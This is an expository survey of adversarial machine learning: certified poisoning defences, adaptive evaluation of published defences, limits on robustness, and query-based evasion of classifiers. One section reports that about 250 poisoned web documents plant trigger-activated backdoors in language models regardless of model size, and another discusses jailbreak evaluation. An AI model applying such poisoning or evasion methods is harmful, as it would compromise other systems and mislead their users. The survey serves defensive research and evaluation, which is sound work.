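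If 50 models vote 35 to 15, each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. Nine poisoned examples, whatever they contain, can only narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the outcome unchanged. A tenth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part of the training data, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four alterations.

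The proof makes no assumptions about what the poisoned data look like or how the clean data are distributed. Unlike the guarantee for robust statistics, it also holds for each input separately. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the proof extends to attackers who also add a pattern to the input when the classifier is used, as long as the pattern would not fool models trained on clean data.

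The defense lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The last column below gives the number of additions or removals that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images, counting only images it labels correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
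| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The defense can never withstand more changes than half the number of models, which is a reason to train many. But when the parts of the training data become too small to learn from, the models disagree and the margin shrinks, as happens with CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Digits are easy enough that a model trained on 20 to 50 of them is still useful. For CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to about 0.02% of the 50,000 training images.

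Results are much better when the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the images without labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and still had an accuracy of 89.02%.

There may be little room to improve on the voting scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided those models use the learning method that needs the fewest examples. Progress would then have to come mostly from learning methods that need less data.

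### How many poisoned documents a language model can absorb

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Until recently, studies of poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attack becomes harder as models grow.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents when models and their training sets are larger. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears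 only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this case, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

A backdoor planted with 250 poisoned documents worked in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model further on selected examples. The backdoor in those tests made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed.

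One earlier study assumed a poisoned share of 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest models here. A defence that neutralised any bad data making up 0.1% of the training set would therefore cope easily with 250 documents. But defenders can no longer assume that a tiny share is harmless, or that more clean data will dilute its effect. Limiting average loss does not help much either, because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger.

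Filtering then means finding 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million, if the rest are of similar length. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in ten thousand would return some 15,000 harmless documents along with any poisoned ones it caught. The protection from voting among models trained on separate parts of the data does depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but to withstand 250 of them the designer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text and all in agreement. Voting also works only for choosing among fixed labels, not for writing text.

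The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a model in public use, because Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. It is also unknown whether the number stays constant in models with far more than 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, but the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

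Later work gives little reason to rely on cleaning the data alone. The subtitle of the 2026 paper *Phantom Transfer* describes poisoning that can survive "data-level defences". Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training text, so a search for it would find nothing.

Souly and colleagues point out one advantage for the designer, who can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists defences applied after training, which detect poisoned models or inputs that contain a trigger, or retrain the model to behave normally. These defences require access to the model's internals and a small set of examples known to be clean.

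## Testing defences against attackers who know them

The outlier filters that Koh and colleagues tested stopped existing poisoning attacks but not attacks designed to get past the filters. A designer who ran only the existing attacks would have thought the filters worked. Many published defences against evasion also did well in their designers' own tests but failed when someone else designed an attack for them.

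### What makes a test adaptive

An adaptive attack is one built after the defence is complete, using everything the attacker model allows the attacker to know about it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give this definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They add that if the designer then changes the defence, an adaptive attack must account for the change. They compare a final adaptive attack to the held-out test data in ordinary machine learning.

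Evaluators can instead run a fixed set of existing attacks with their usual settings. This is quicker and makes defences easier to compare, but researchers developed those attacks against earlier classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such attacks may work poorly or fail against a new defence even if just as many damaging changes to the input remain possible.

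The way a tester combines the results of several attacks matters too. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguishes average vulnerability from vulnerability to an attacker who picks the best attack for each input. If I(x, a) is 1 when attack a succeeds on input x and 0 when it fails, the two measures are

average vulnerability = average over x and a of I(x, a)

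adaptive vulnerability = average over x of [ max over a of I(x, a) ]

Suppose a designer tries three attacks on 100 spam emails. The first gets emails 1 to 5 past the filter, the second gets 6 to 10 past it, and the third gets 11 to 15 past it. Each attack succeeds on 5% of the emails, so the average vulnerability is 5%. An attacker who knows which attack works on which email gets 15% of them through. This rate can never be lower than the average, because the best attack on each email does at least as well as the average attack on it.

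If all three attacks succeeded on the same five emails, both measures would be 5%. Adding near-copies of an attack therefore makes a test longer without making it much stricter. Even the 15% covers only three attacks, and an attacker who studies the filter may invent a fourth.

### When the search fails but the errors remain

Most tests of neural networks follow the gradient, so they can stall, as the search did on the PDF detectors from 2013, even when damaging changes exist. Designers can easily create this problem by accident.

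Suppose a network gives the correct class a score one point higher than the only other class. The usual formula turns this lead into a probability of 73%. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, every input keeps its label, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the lead is now 100 points, and the computer rounds the probability to 1. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is that probability, so the gradient becomes zero and an attack that follows the gradient can't start.

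*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network whose scores had this effect. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under an attack that used the ordinary loss. Its accuracy was 41.16% under an attack that used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

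Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradients useless. The cause may be an operation whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly, a random step, or a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to make the output jump. In each layer of the network, it keeps the largest internal values and sets the others to zero, so even a small change to the image can alter which values it keeps.

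Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a network with this defence. One that relied on gradients never succeeded, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Another, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, lowered accuracy to 20.44% without using gradients. When they counted an image as correct only if all four attacks failed on it, accuracy was 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the defence's designers had reported.

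An attacker who can use the gradient is free to ignore it, so a well-run attack with more information should never do worse than one with less. Several warning signs follow from this kind of reasoning:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack prepared without access to the network succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random changes fool the network where the search found nothing.
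- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or the attack still fails when there is no limit on the change.

The last sign that an attack is faulty is a security evaluation curve that levels off above zero accuracy. With no limit on changes to the image, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, so accuracy has to reach zero eventually.

### Two re-examinations of published defences

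In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but did not prove it. Seven of the nine defences depended on obfuscated gradients. The team defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time.

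The other two defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, performed as claimed. But the variant's designers had claimed only 16% accuracy against changes of about 4 levels, where Mądry and colleagues' method scored over 70%. A defence can therefore pass re-examination simply because its designers claimed little for it.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. None kept all its claimed robustness, though some kept part of it.

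The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack for some of the defences in the two studies. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 8 levels.

| Defence | Year re-examined | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of brightness, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning each image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Masking and reconstructing each image | 2020 | 35% | 15% |
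| Masking and reconstructing, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier checked by a detector for each class | 2020 | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors used as the classifier | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Both defences that included adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which scored 47% in the 2018 study and over 40% in the 2020 one. The added component probably weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to withstand stronger ones.

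Tramèr and colleagues had expected the detector defence to hold, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". In the version that checks a classifier, the system rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and that one detector. But the designers' attack could use part of its permitted change to the image to raise other detectors' scores, which did not help get the image accepted. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, targeted only that class's detector, and kept the best result.

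In tests of another defence, the designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, although the choice between those two usually makes a difference of a few percentage points at most. The gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code, where they found that the attack left out a standard step. The designers said they had left it out on purpose.

The 2018 sample is close to complete for one conference, so two survivors out of nine is a fair description of that year's papers. The 2020 sample was meant to be varied, so thirteen failures out of thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for all defences. But most of the thirteen had already been through a test that was meant to be adaptive, which shows that such tests can be far too weak. The teams behind the defences all accepted the new results, except for one that did not reply.

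### Guidelines, automatic tests and warning signs

The guidelines of Carlini and colleagues appeared in 2019, between the two re-examinations. They ask designers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and then to try as hard as possible to defeat their own defence. A test should include at least the following steps:

1. Attack the complete defence, including any step that processes the input first.
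2. Double the number of search steps and check that the attack doesn't improve. If it does, the search was too short.
3. Try attacks that don't use gradients, and attacks prepared on a similar network without the defence.
4. Count an input as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it.
5. Publish the code and the trained network so that others can repeat the test.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not meet all of them. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still evaluate their defences poorly, and blamed the need to adjust the attacks by hand for each new defence.

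Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses, to work without adjustment. Two of its four attacks follow the gradient and shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label, and the fourth is the random search that worked against k-winners-take-all. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

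Of 49 networks that involve no randomness, 48 were less accurate under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from an attack that needed much more computation.

AutoAttack always uses the same four attacks and adapts only by choosing the best one for each image. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until it passes may end up with one that resists little besides those four. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. These positions are compatible, because an automatic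 test can expose a weak defence with little effort even though passing it is only weak evidence of robustness.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one found by an automatic search. AutoAttack is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks for convergence and the variety of its attacks.

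RobustBench partly makes up for the fixed test by accepting lower robust accuracy figures from outsiders, but the reliability of those figures depends on how hard outsiders have tried to attack each network. By late 2022 the leaderboard had more than 120 entries, so outsiders may have made little effort to attack many of them.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2021) provides automatic checks on the attack instead of the defence. Some look for gradients that give the search no useful direction, and others look for mistakes in how the attack ran. For example, an attack may find an image that the network misclassifies halfway through its search, but keep searching and return a final image that the network classifies correctly. The tester then records a failure although the attack had succeeded. The indicator for this mistake is 1 if the final image fails but an earlier one worked,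 and 0 otherwise.

This mistake affected versions of a standard attack in the four most widely used software libraries, so many researchers could have made it without knowing. AutoAttack had a related flaw in that it returned the original image when it found no damaging change, which made it unreliable for preparing images on one network to use against another. The indicators cover only failures that researchers have already identified, so a test that triggers none of them may still have the wrong objective or be weaker than an attack that nobody has tried.

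*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many assessments still use mismatched models, unverified attack code or unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. The ranking helps testers pick a sound implementation, but an attack that ranks first on existing networks may fail against a new kind of defence.

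### What a failed attack proves

When an attack succeeds on an image, it proves that the network is not robust there. When it fails, the network may be robust or the search may have missed something. Accuracy under attack counts every failed attack in the defence's favour, so it is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified accuracy counts only images with a proof, so it is a lower bound. For the same test images and the same perturbation set,

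certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Croce and Hein tested a network that classifies handwritten digits, whose designers had proved that at least 93.32% of its answers on the test set were correct and robust. The designers' own attack left accuracy at 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 93.96%. Together, the proof and AutoAttack's result show that the true figure lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so no future attack within the same limits can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points.

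Few defences have bounds this close. An uncertified network has no proved lower bound above zero, however many attacks have failed against it. Failed attacks are still evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attacks were and how hard people tried. Adversarial training has more of this evidence than most defences because it has withstood many independent attempts to defeat it. A defence that scores 50% may be no more robust than one that scores 45%, because it may only have faced a weaker attack.

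Proofs are also limited because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a certified accuracy applies only to the inputs in the test set, and the inputs that matter in use are outside that set.

### How much to assume about the attacker

Testing a defence against attackers who know it may seem excessive to someone who runs a spam filter. Spammers don't have the filter's weights, and few would spend days computing the best disguise for one email. If the filter stops real attackers, its failure against a hypothetical expert with unlimited time might not matter.

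Carlini and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that evaluating a defence for a particular spam filter, whose attackers can't inspect the model, requires different tests from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. They also say anyone re-examining a defence must stay within the attacker model its designer stated. An attack that makes larger changes than the attacker model allows may reveal something useful, but it doesn't refute the designer's claim.

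The designer has to state the limits on the attacker and have a reason to believe they will hold. Keeping the method secret isn't enough, because methods leak and attackers can probe a system from outside. A defence may depend on a small secret, such as a random number, if the designer can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out from the system's answers. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, since anyone who knows what the output should be can find the number by subtraction.

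Limits on an attacker's computation are even harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues argue that one classifier is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that almost any realistic attacker who can compute 100 search steps can also compute 1,000.

A service can limit attempts because it sees each one. Suppose every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the service closes an account after ten failures. An attacker with one account then has a 9.6% chance of getting through, but one with 50 accounts gets 500 attempts and a 99.3% chance. The attacker model should therefore use the number of attempts an attacker can make across all accounts, rather than the limit for one account. That number depends on how difficult it is to open new accounts.

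The objection is right that an attacker model can be too strong, as the rule designed around perfect biometric fakes showed. Still, testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence is a sensible starting point when the designer can't say what will keep attackers from learning about it. If the defence fails, the designer at least knows which secrets and limits its security depends on.

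### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers can agree on what to measure when they test image classifiers. The attacker may change each brightness value by up to a stated amount, and a wrong label counts as an error. Rando and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that progress was slow even on such "toy" problems and that weak evaluations often held it back. They consider the situation worse for language models, where the problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

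Defences for language models are hard to test partly because the models are general-purpose, so there is no single task to secure. A jailbreak prompt can have any wording and any length, so the 8-level limit has no natural equivalent. Judging success is also harder. A program can check whether an image classifier answered "cat", but deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave that to another language model. When the measured success rate falls, the defence may have improved, the attack may have been weak, or the grader may have missed some harmful answers.

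In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they got past twelve recent defences for language models, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. That resembles the result of 2020, but language models have no equivalent of the digit network's 93.32%, a proved lower bound below which the measured figure cannot fall.

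## What limits robustness

Many defences have failed, but this doesn't prove that no good defence exists. Since 2018, researchers have looked for proofs that robustness has limits. Each proof relies on assumptions about the data, the attacker or the classifier, and applies to a real system only if that system meets them.

### Features that help until an attacker reverses them

Adversarially trained networks usually label unaltered inputs less accurately than ordinary networks do. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple example in which no robust classifier can avoid this loss of accuracy.

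In a simple example, every input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η in class +1 or −η in class −1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

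An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 by shifting them against the true class. The sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate.

No classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the strong one. Among 10,000 untouched inputs, the strong feature is wrong for about 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right by following the weak features. But an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like one of the 500, because its strong feature points to one class and its weak features to the other. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least 80% of the time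 here too, and gets at most 20% of these inputs right because the attack has made the weak features wrong. These inputs make up 95% of the total, so accuracy under attack is at most 19%. The other 5% look like ordinary members of the wrong class, so they don't raise this limit.

In general, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p at 0.95, an accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of up to 76%. More training data can't change this.

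*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this construction do not meet its definition of adversarial examples. The attack makes an input far more typical of the other class, so even someone who knew the data perfectly would give it the other label if they didn't know about the attack. This objection matters for photographs, where the right label depends on what the picture shows, but less for spam, because a sales pitch is still spam however ordinary its other words become.

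### Whether real data behave this way

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label. When they trained classifiers on only the more strongly related pixels, accuracy fell and robustness rose.

The construction also needs an attacker strong enough to move the weak features from one class average to the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared usual attack strengths with the distances between real classes. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any brightness value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair of images with different labels differed by about 54 levels out of 255, while the benchmark lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. In a collection of house numbers, the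 closest such pair differed by 24 levels after they removed three faulty examples.

If images of different classes are always more than 16 levels apart, a classifier that chooses the class nearest to the input is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to 8 levels. An altered image is at most 8 levels from its own class and more than 8 from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness on these images comes from training methods and is not inherent in the data.

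But their rule needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and a designer has only the training images. In their tests, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Better training closed part of the gap. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one method's accuracy on house numbers from 54% to 62% for attacked images and from 92% to 94% for unattacked ones.

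### The extra examples that robust learning needs

A classifier that is more robust on training images than on test images suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm.

In this model, the inputs of each class scatter around a central point. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. The designer can use a single example from the first class as the classifier's weights. A new input from that class then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

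Most of each weight is noise. On ordinary inputs the noise largely cancels, but an attacker can shift every feature against its weight so that the effects add up. A shift of 0.5 per feature, a tenth of the noise, lowers the score by about 20,000, and the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight to a fifth. The same attack then lowers the score by about 5,800, too little to change the label.

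Schmidt and colleagues studied the hardest version of this model in which one example is still enough for ordinary learning. They showed that robust learning then needs on the order of ε²√d examples, where ε is the largest shift per feature and d is the number of features, although their lower bound is smaller by a factor of log d. At a fixed attack strength, a classifier with a hundred times as many features therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples.

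They also found that the extra requirement disappears when every feature is either +1 or −1 and the attacker can only shift it slightly, because rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes the attack. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black or white, and adding a rounding step made digit classifiers nearly as robust to moderate changes as the best classifiers of the time. Rounding doesn't help a spam filter, because its features are already yes or no and the spammer flips them completely.

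The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and cases where the classifier changes its answer when the input is altered. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce it. The large gains on CIFAR-10 from additional and synthetic images fit the view that a shortage of data was limiting robustness. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models more data can at first widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard classifiers.

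### Errors close to almost every input

In spaces with many dimensions, even a very rare error can be close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point lies on, and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. When they searched along the inner sphere, they still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

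The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above a chosen equator has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and the errors are as far from the other points as possible, in a cap around one pole. To contain 1% of the sphere, the cap must reach down to a height of 0.104, so a typical point is only about that far from it. In n dimensions, with a share μ of the sphere misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

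Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles this distance, to 0.21.

This limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose structure suited the task on 50 million points, and it learned the boundary perfectly. When trained on one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were wrong, and the search could find errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the spheres task robustly.

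Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit without assuming that the classifier makes errors on untouched inputs. Scale every brightness value to run from 0 to 1, and take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is misclassified, or within Euclidean distance ε of a misclassified image, with probability at least

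1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, with 1 meaning that its images are spread evenly over the whole space. A large U weakens the result. At 1.74, the Euclidean distance that the CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels allows, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about two billion. That sounds like an extreme density, but it takes very little structure to reach it. If just 31 of an image's 3,072 brightness values stay in the lower half of their range throughout a class, U is already at least 2³¹, or 2.1 billion.

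Shafahi and colleagues argue that robustness depends more on how varied the images are than on how many pixels they have. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the dimension, but the Euclidean distance needed to fool every possible classifier exactly doubles, as does the Euclidean length of the image. They say that whether such errors are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attack strength and the measure of distance.

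People recognise objects despite small changes to an image, so a fairly robust classifier for natural images already exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. If a classifier withstands changes of size ε, the inputs it protects must lie at least ε inside the region for their class. In many dimensions, almost none of a region's volume is that far inside. For example, taking 1% off the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space. Pal and colleagues also proved that a robust classifier exists when the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart, but the proof doesn't provide a general method for finding it.

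### The size of the classifier

A classifier that fits its training data may have to be very large to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Fitting n examples generally takes about n adjustable weights. They proved that fitting n examples of dimension d smoothly takes about n × d. With p weights, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

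√(nd/p)

With n training examples and inputs of dimension d = 10,000, a classifier with n weights has a Lipschitz constant of around 100 or more, while one with nd weights can bring it down to around 1.

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the weights are not enormous, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match varied labels. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples of dimension d is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A classifier with p weights can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

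Bubeck and Sellke compared their law of robustness with results from digit networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. If the digits really vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law suggests that a robust network needs between 1 million and 10 million weights. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion weights, at least ten times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative, because the law concerns Euclidean distance and training error, while the experiments limited the change to each pixel and measured test accuracy.

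Under the law, size is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues got better results from a smaller network trained on more images. A designer can also avoid this size requirement by stopping training before the classifier fits the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped.

### How much secrecy is worth

Keeping a classifier secret should make damaging changes harder to find, but an attacker may still find them by testing messages. Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who knows the features, has one message that the spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit trial messages and see their labels. They proved that, for a linear classifier with continuous features, this attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter, using a number of trials that grows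 only polynomially with the number of features. Their algorithms also worked on real spam data.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this to classifiers for which either the blocked region or the accepted region is convex. When the blocked region is convex and cost is proportional to the total change, a simple version of the search works as follows:

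1. Start with a cost at which evasion is known to work and a lower one at which everything is blocked.
2. Pick a cost C between them, the square root of their product.
3. Change one feature at a time, up or down, by as much as C pays for, and submit each result.
4. If any of them passes, C becomes the new upper limit. If the classifier blocks them all, C becomes the new lower limit.
5. Repeat until the two limits are close enough.

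The search can raise the lower limit in step 4 because a convex region that contains every single-feature change of a given cost also contains every combination of changes with that total cost. With 1,000 features, each round takes up to 2,000 trials. If the limits start at 1 and 1,000, the attacker can find an evasion within 10% of the minimum cost in seven rounds, or at most 14,000 trials.

An attacker can evade a classifier without reconstructing it. The number of trials needed to map the whole boundary of a general convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find one evasion that changes the attack only slightly does not. Keeping a classifier secret can therefore protect its details but do little to prevent evasion.

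Most neural networks have no convex region of this kind, so the guarantee does not cover them. The substitute trained on 100 labelled PDF files shows that an attacker may not need that guarantee. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes Vorobeychik and Li's more general result that any efficiently learnable classifier can also be reverse engineered efficiently. The difficulty of reverse engineering a randomised classifier depends on how the designer randomises it.

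All this assumes that the attacker has unlimited trials against a classifier that doesn't change, so secrecy is more useful when combined with limits on trials. The search also assumes that the attacker can set each feature to any value, but word counts in an email must be whole numbers.

### From features to real emails and programs

The simulated attacks in earlier sections mostly worked in feature space, changing the numbers a classifier takes as input. Real attackers work in problem space, changing emails, apps and files. In 2020, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues examined the mismatch between the two. Some changes in feature space don't correspond to any working program or readable email, and some changes attackers can make in problem space fall outside the set the designer considered.

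Real edits often change several features at once. Suppose an email containing "prize" and "click" scores 3.5 on the original six-word filter, and a spammer wants to add "seminar". Adding that word alone would lower the score to 0.5. But if the only natural wording is "free seminar", the email also gains "free" and scores 1.5. Similarly, adding harmless code to an app can bring in permissions that the detector treats as suspicious. An evaluation that ignores these side effects overestimates the attacker.

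A threat model that leaves out edits attackers can make is more dangerous than one that includes edits they can't. For example, if a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every brightness value by 255 levels, about 32 times the usual limit, though it still looks the same to a person. Designers are less likely to miss such changes if they start from the edits attackers can make and then work out how those edits affect the features.

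### Protection against one change can invite another

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed that protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. Tsipras and colleagues' construction can illustrate why. The classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands small shifts to all features, but an attacker who can reverse any single feature defeats it by reversing that one. The same attack barely affects the classifier that averages the weak features, since moving one of 10,000 values by 2 moves the average by 0.0002.

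No classifier can withstand an attacker who can either shift an input's weak features or reverse its strong one. Suppose an input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. It could be a member of class +1 whose weak features were shifted, or a member of class −1 whose strong feature was reversed. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Its robust accuracy can't be much above one half, which a classifier that always predicts the same class also achieves.

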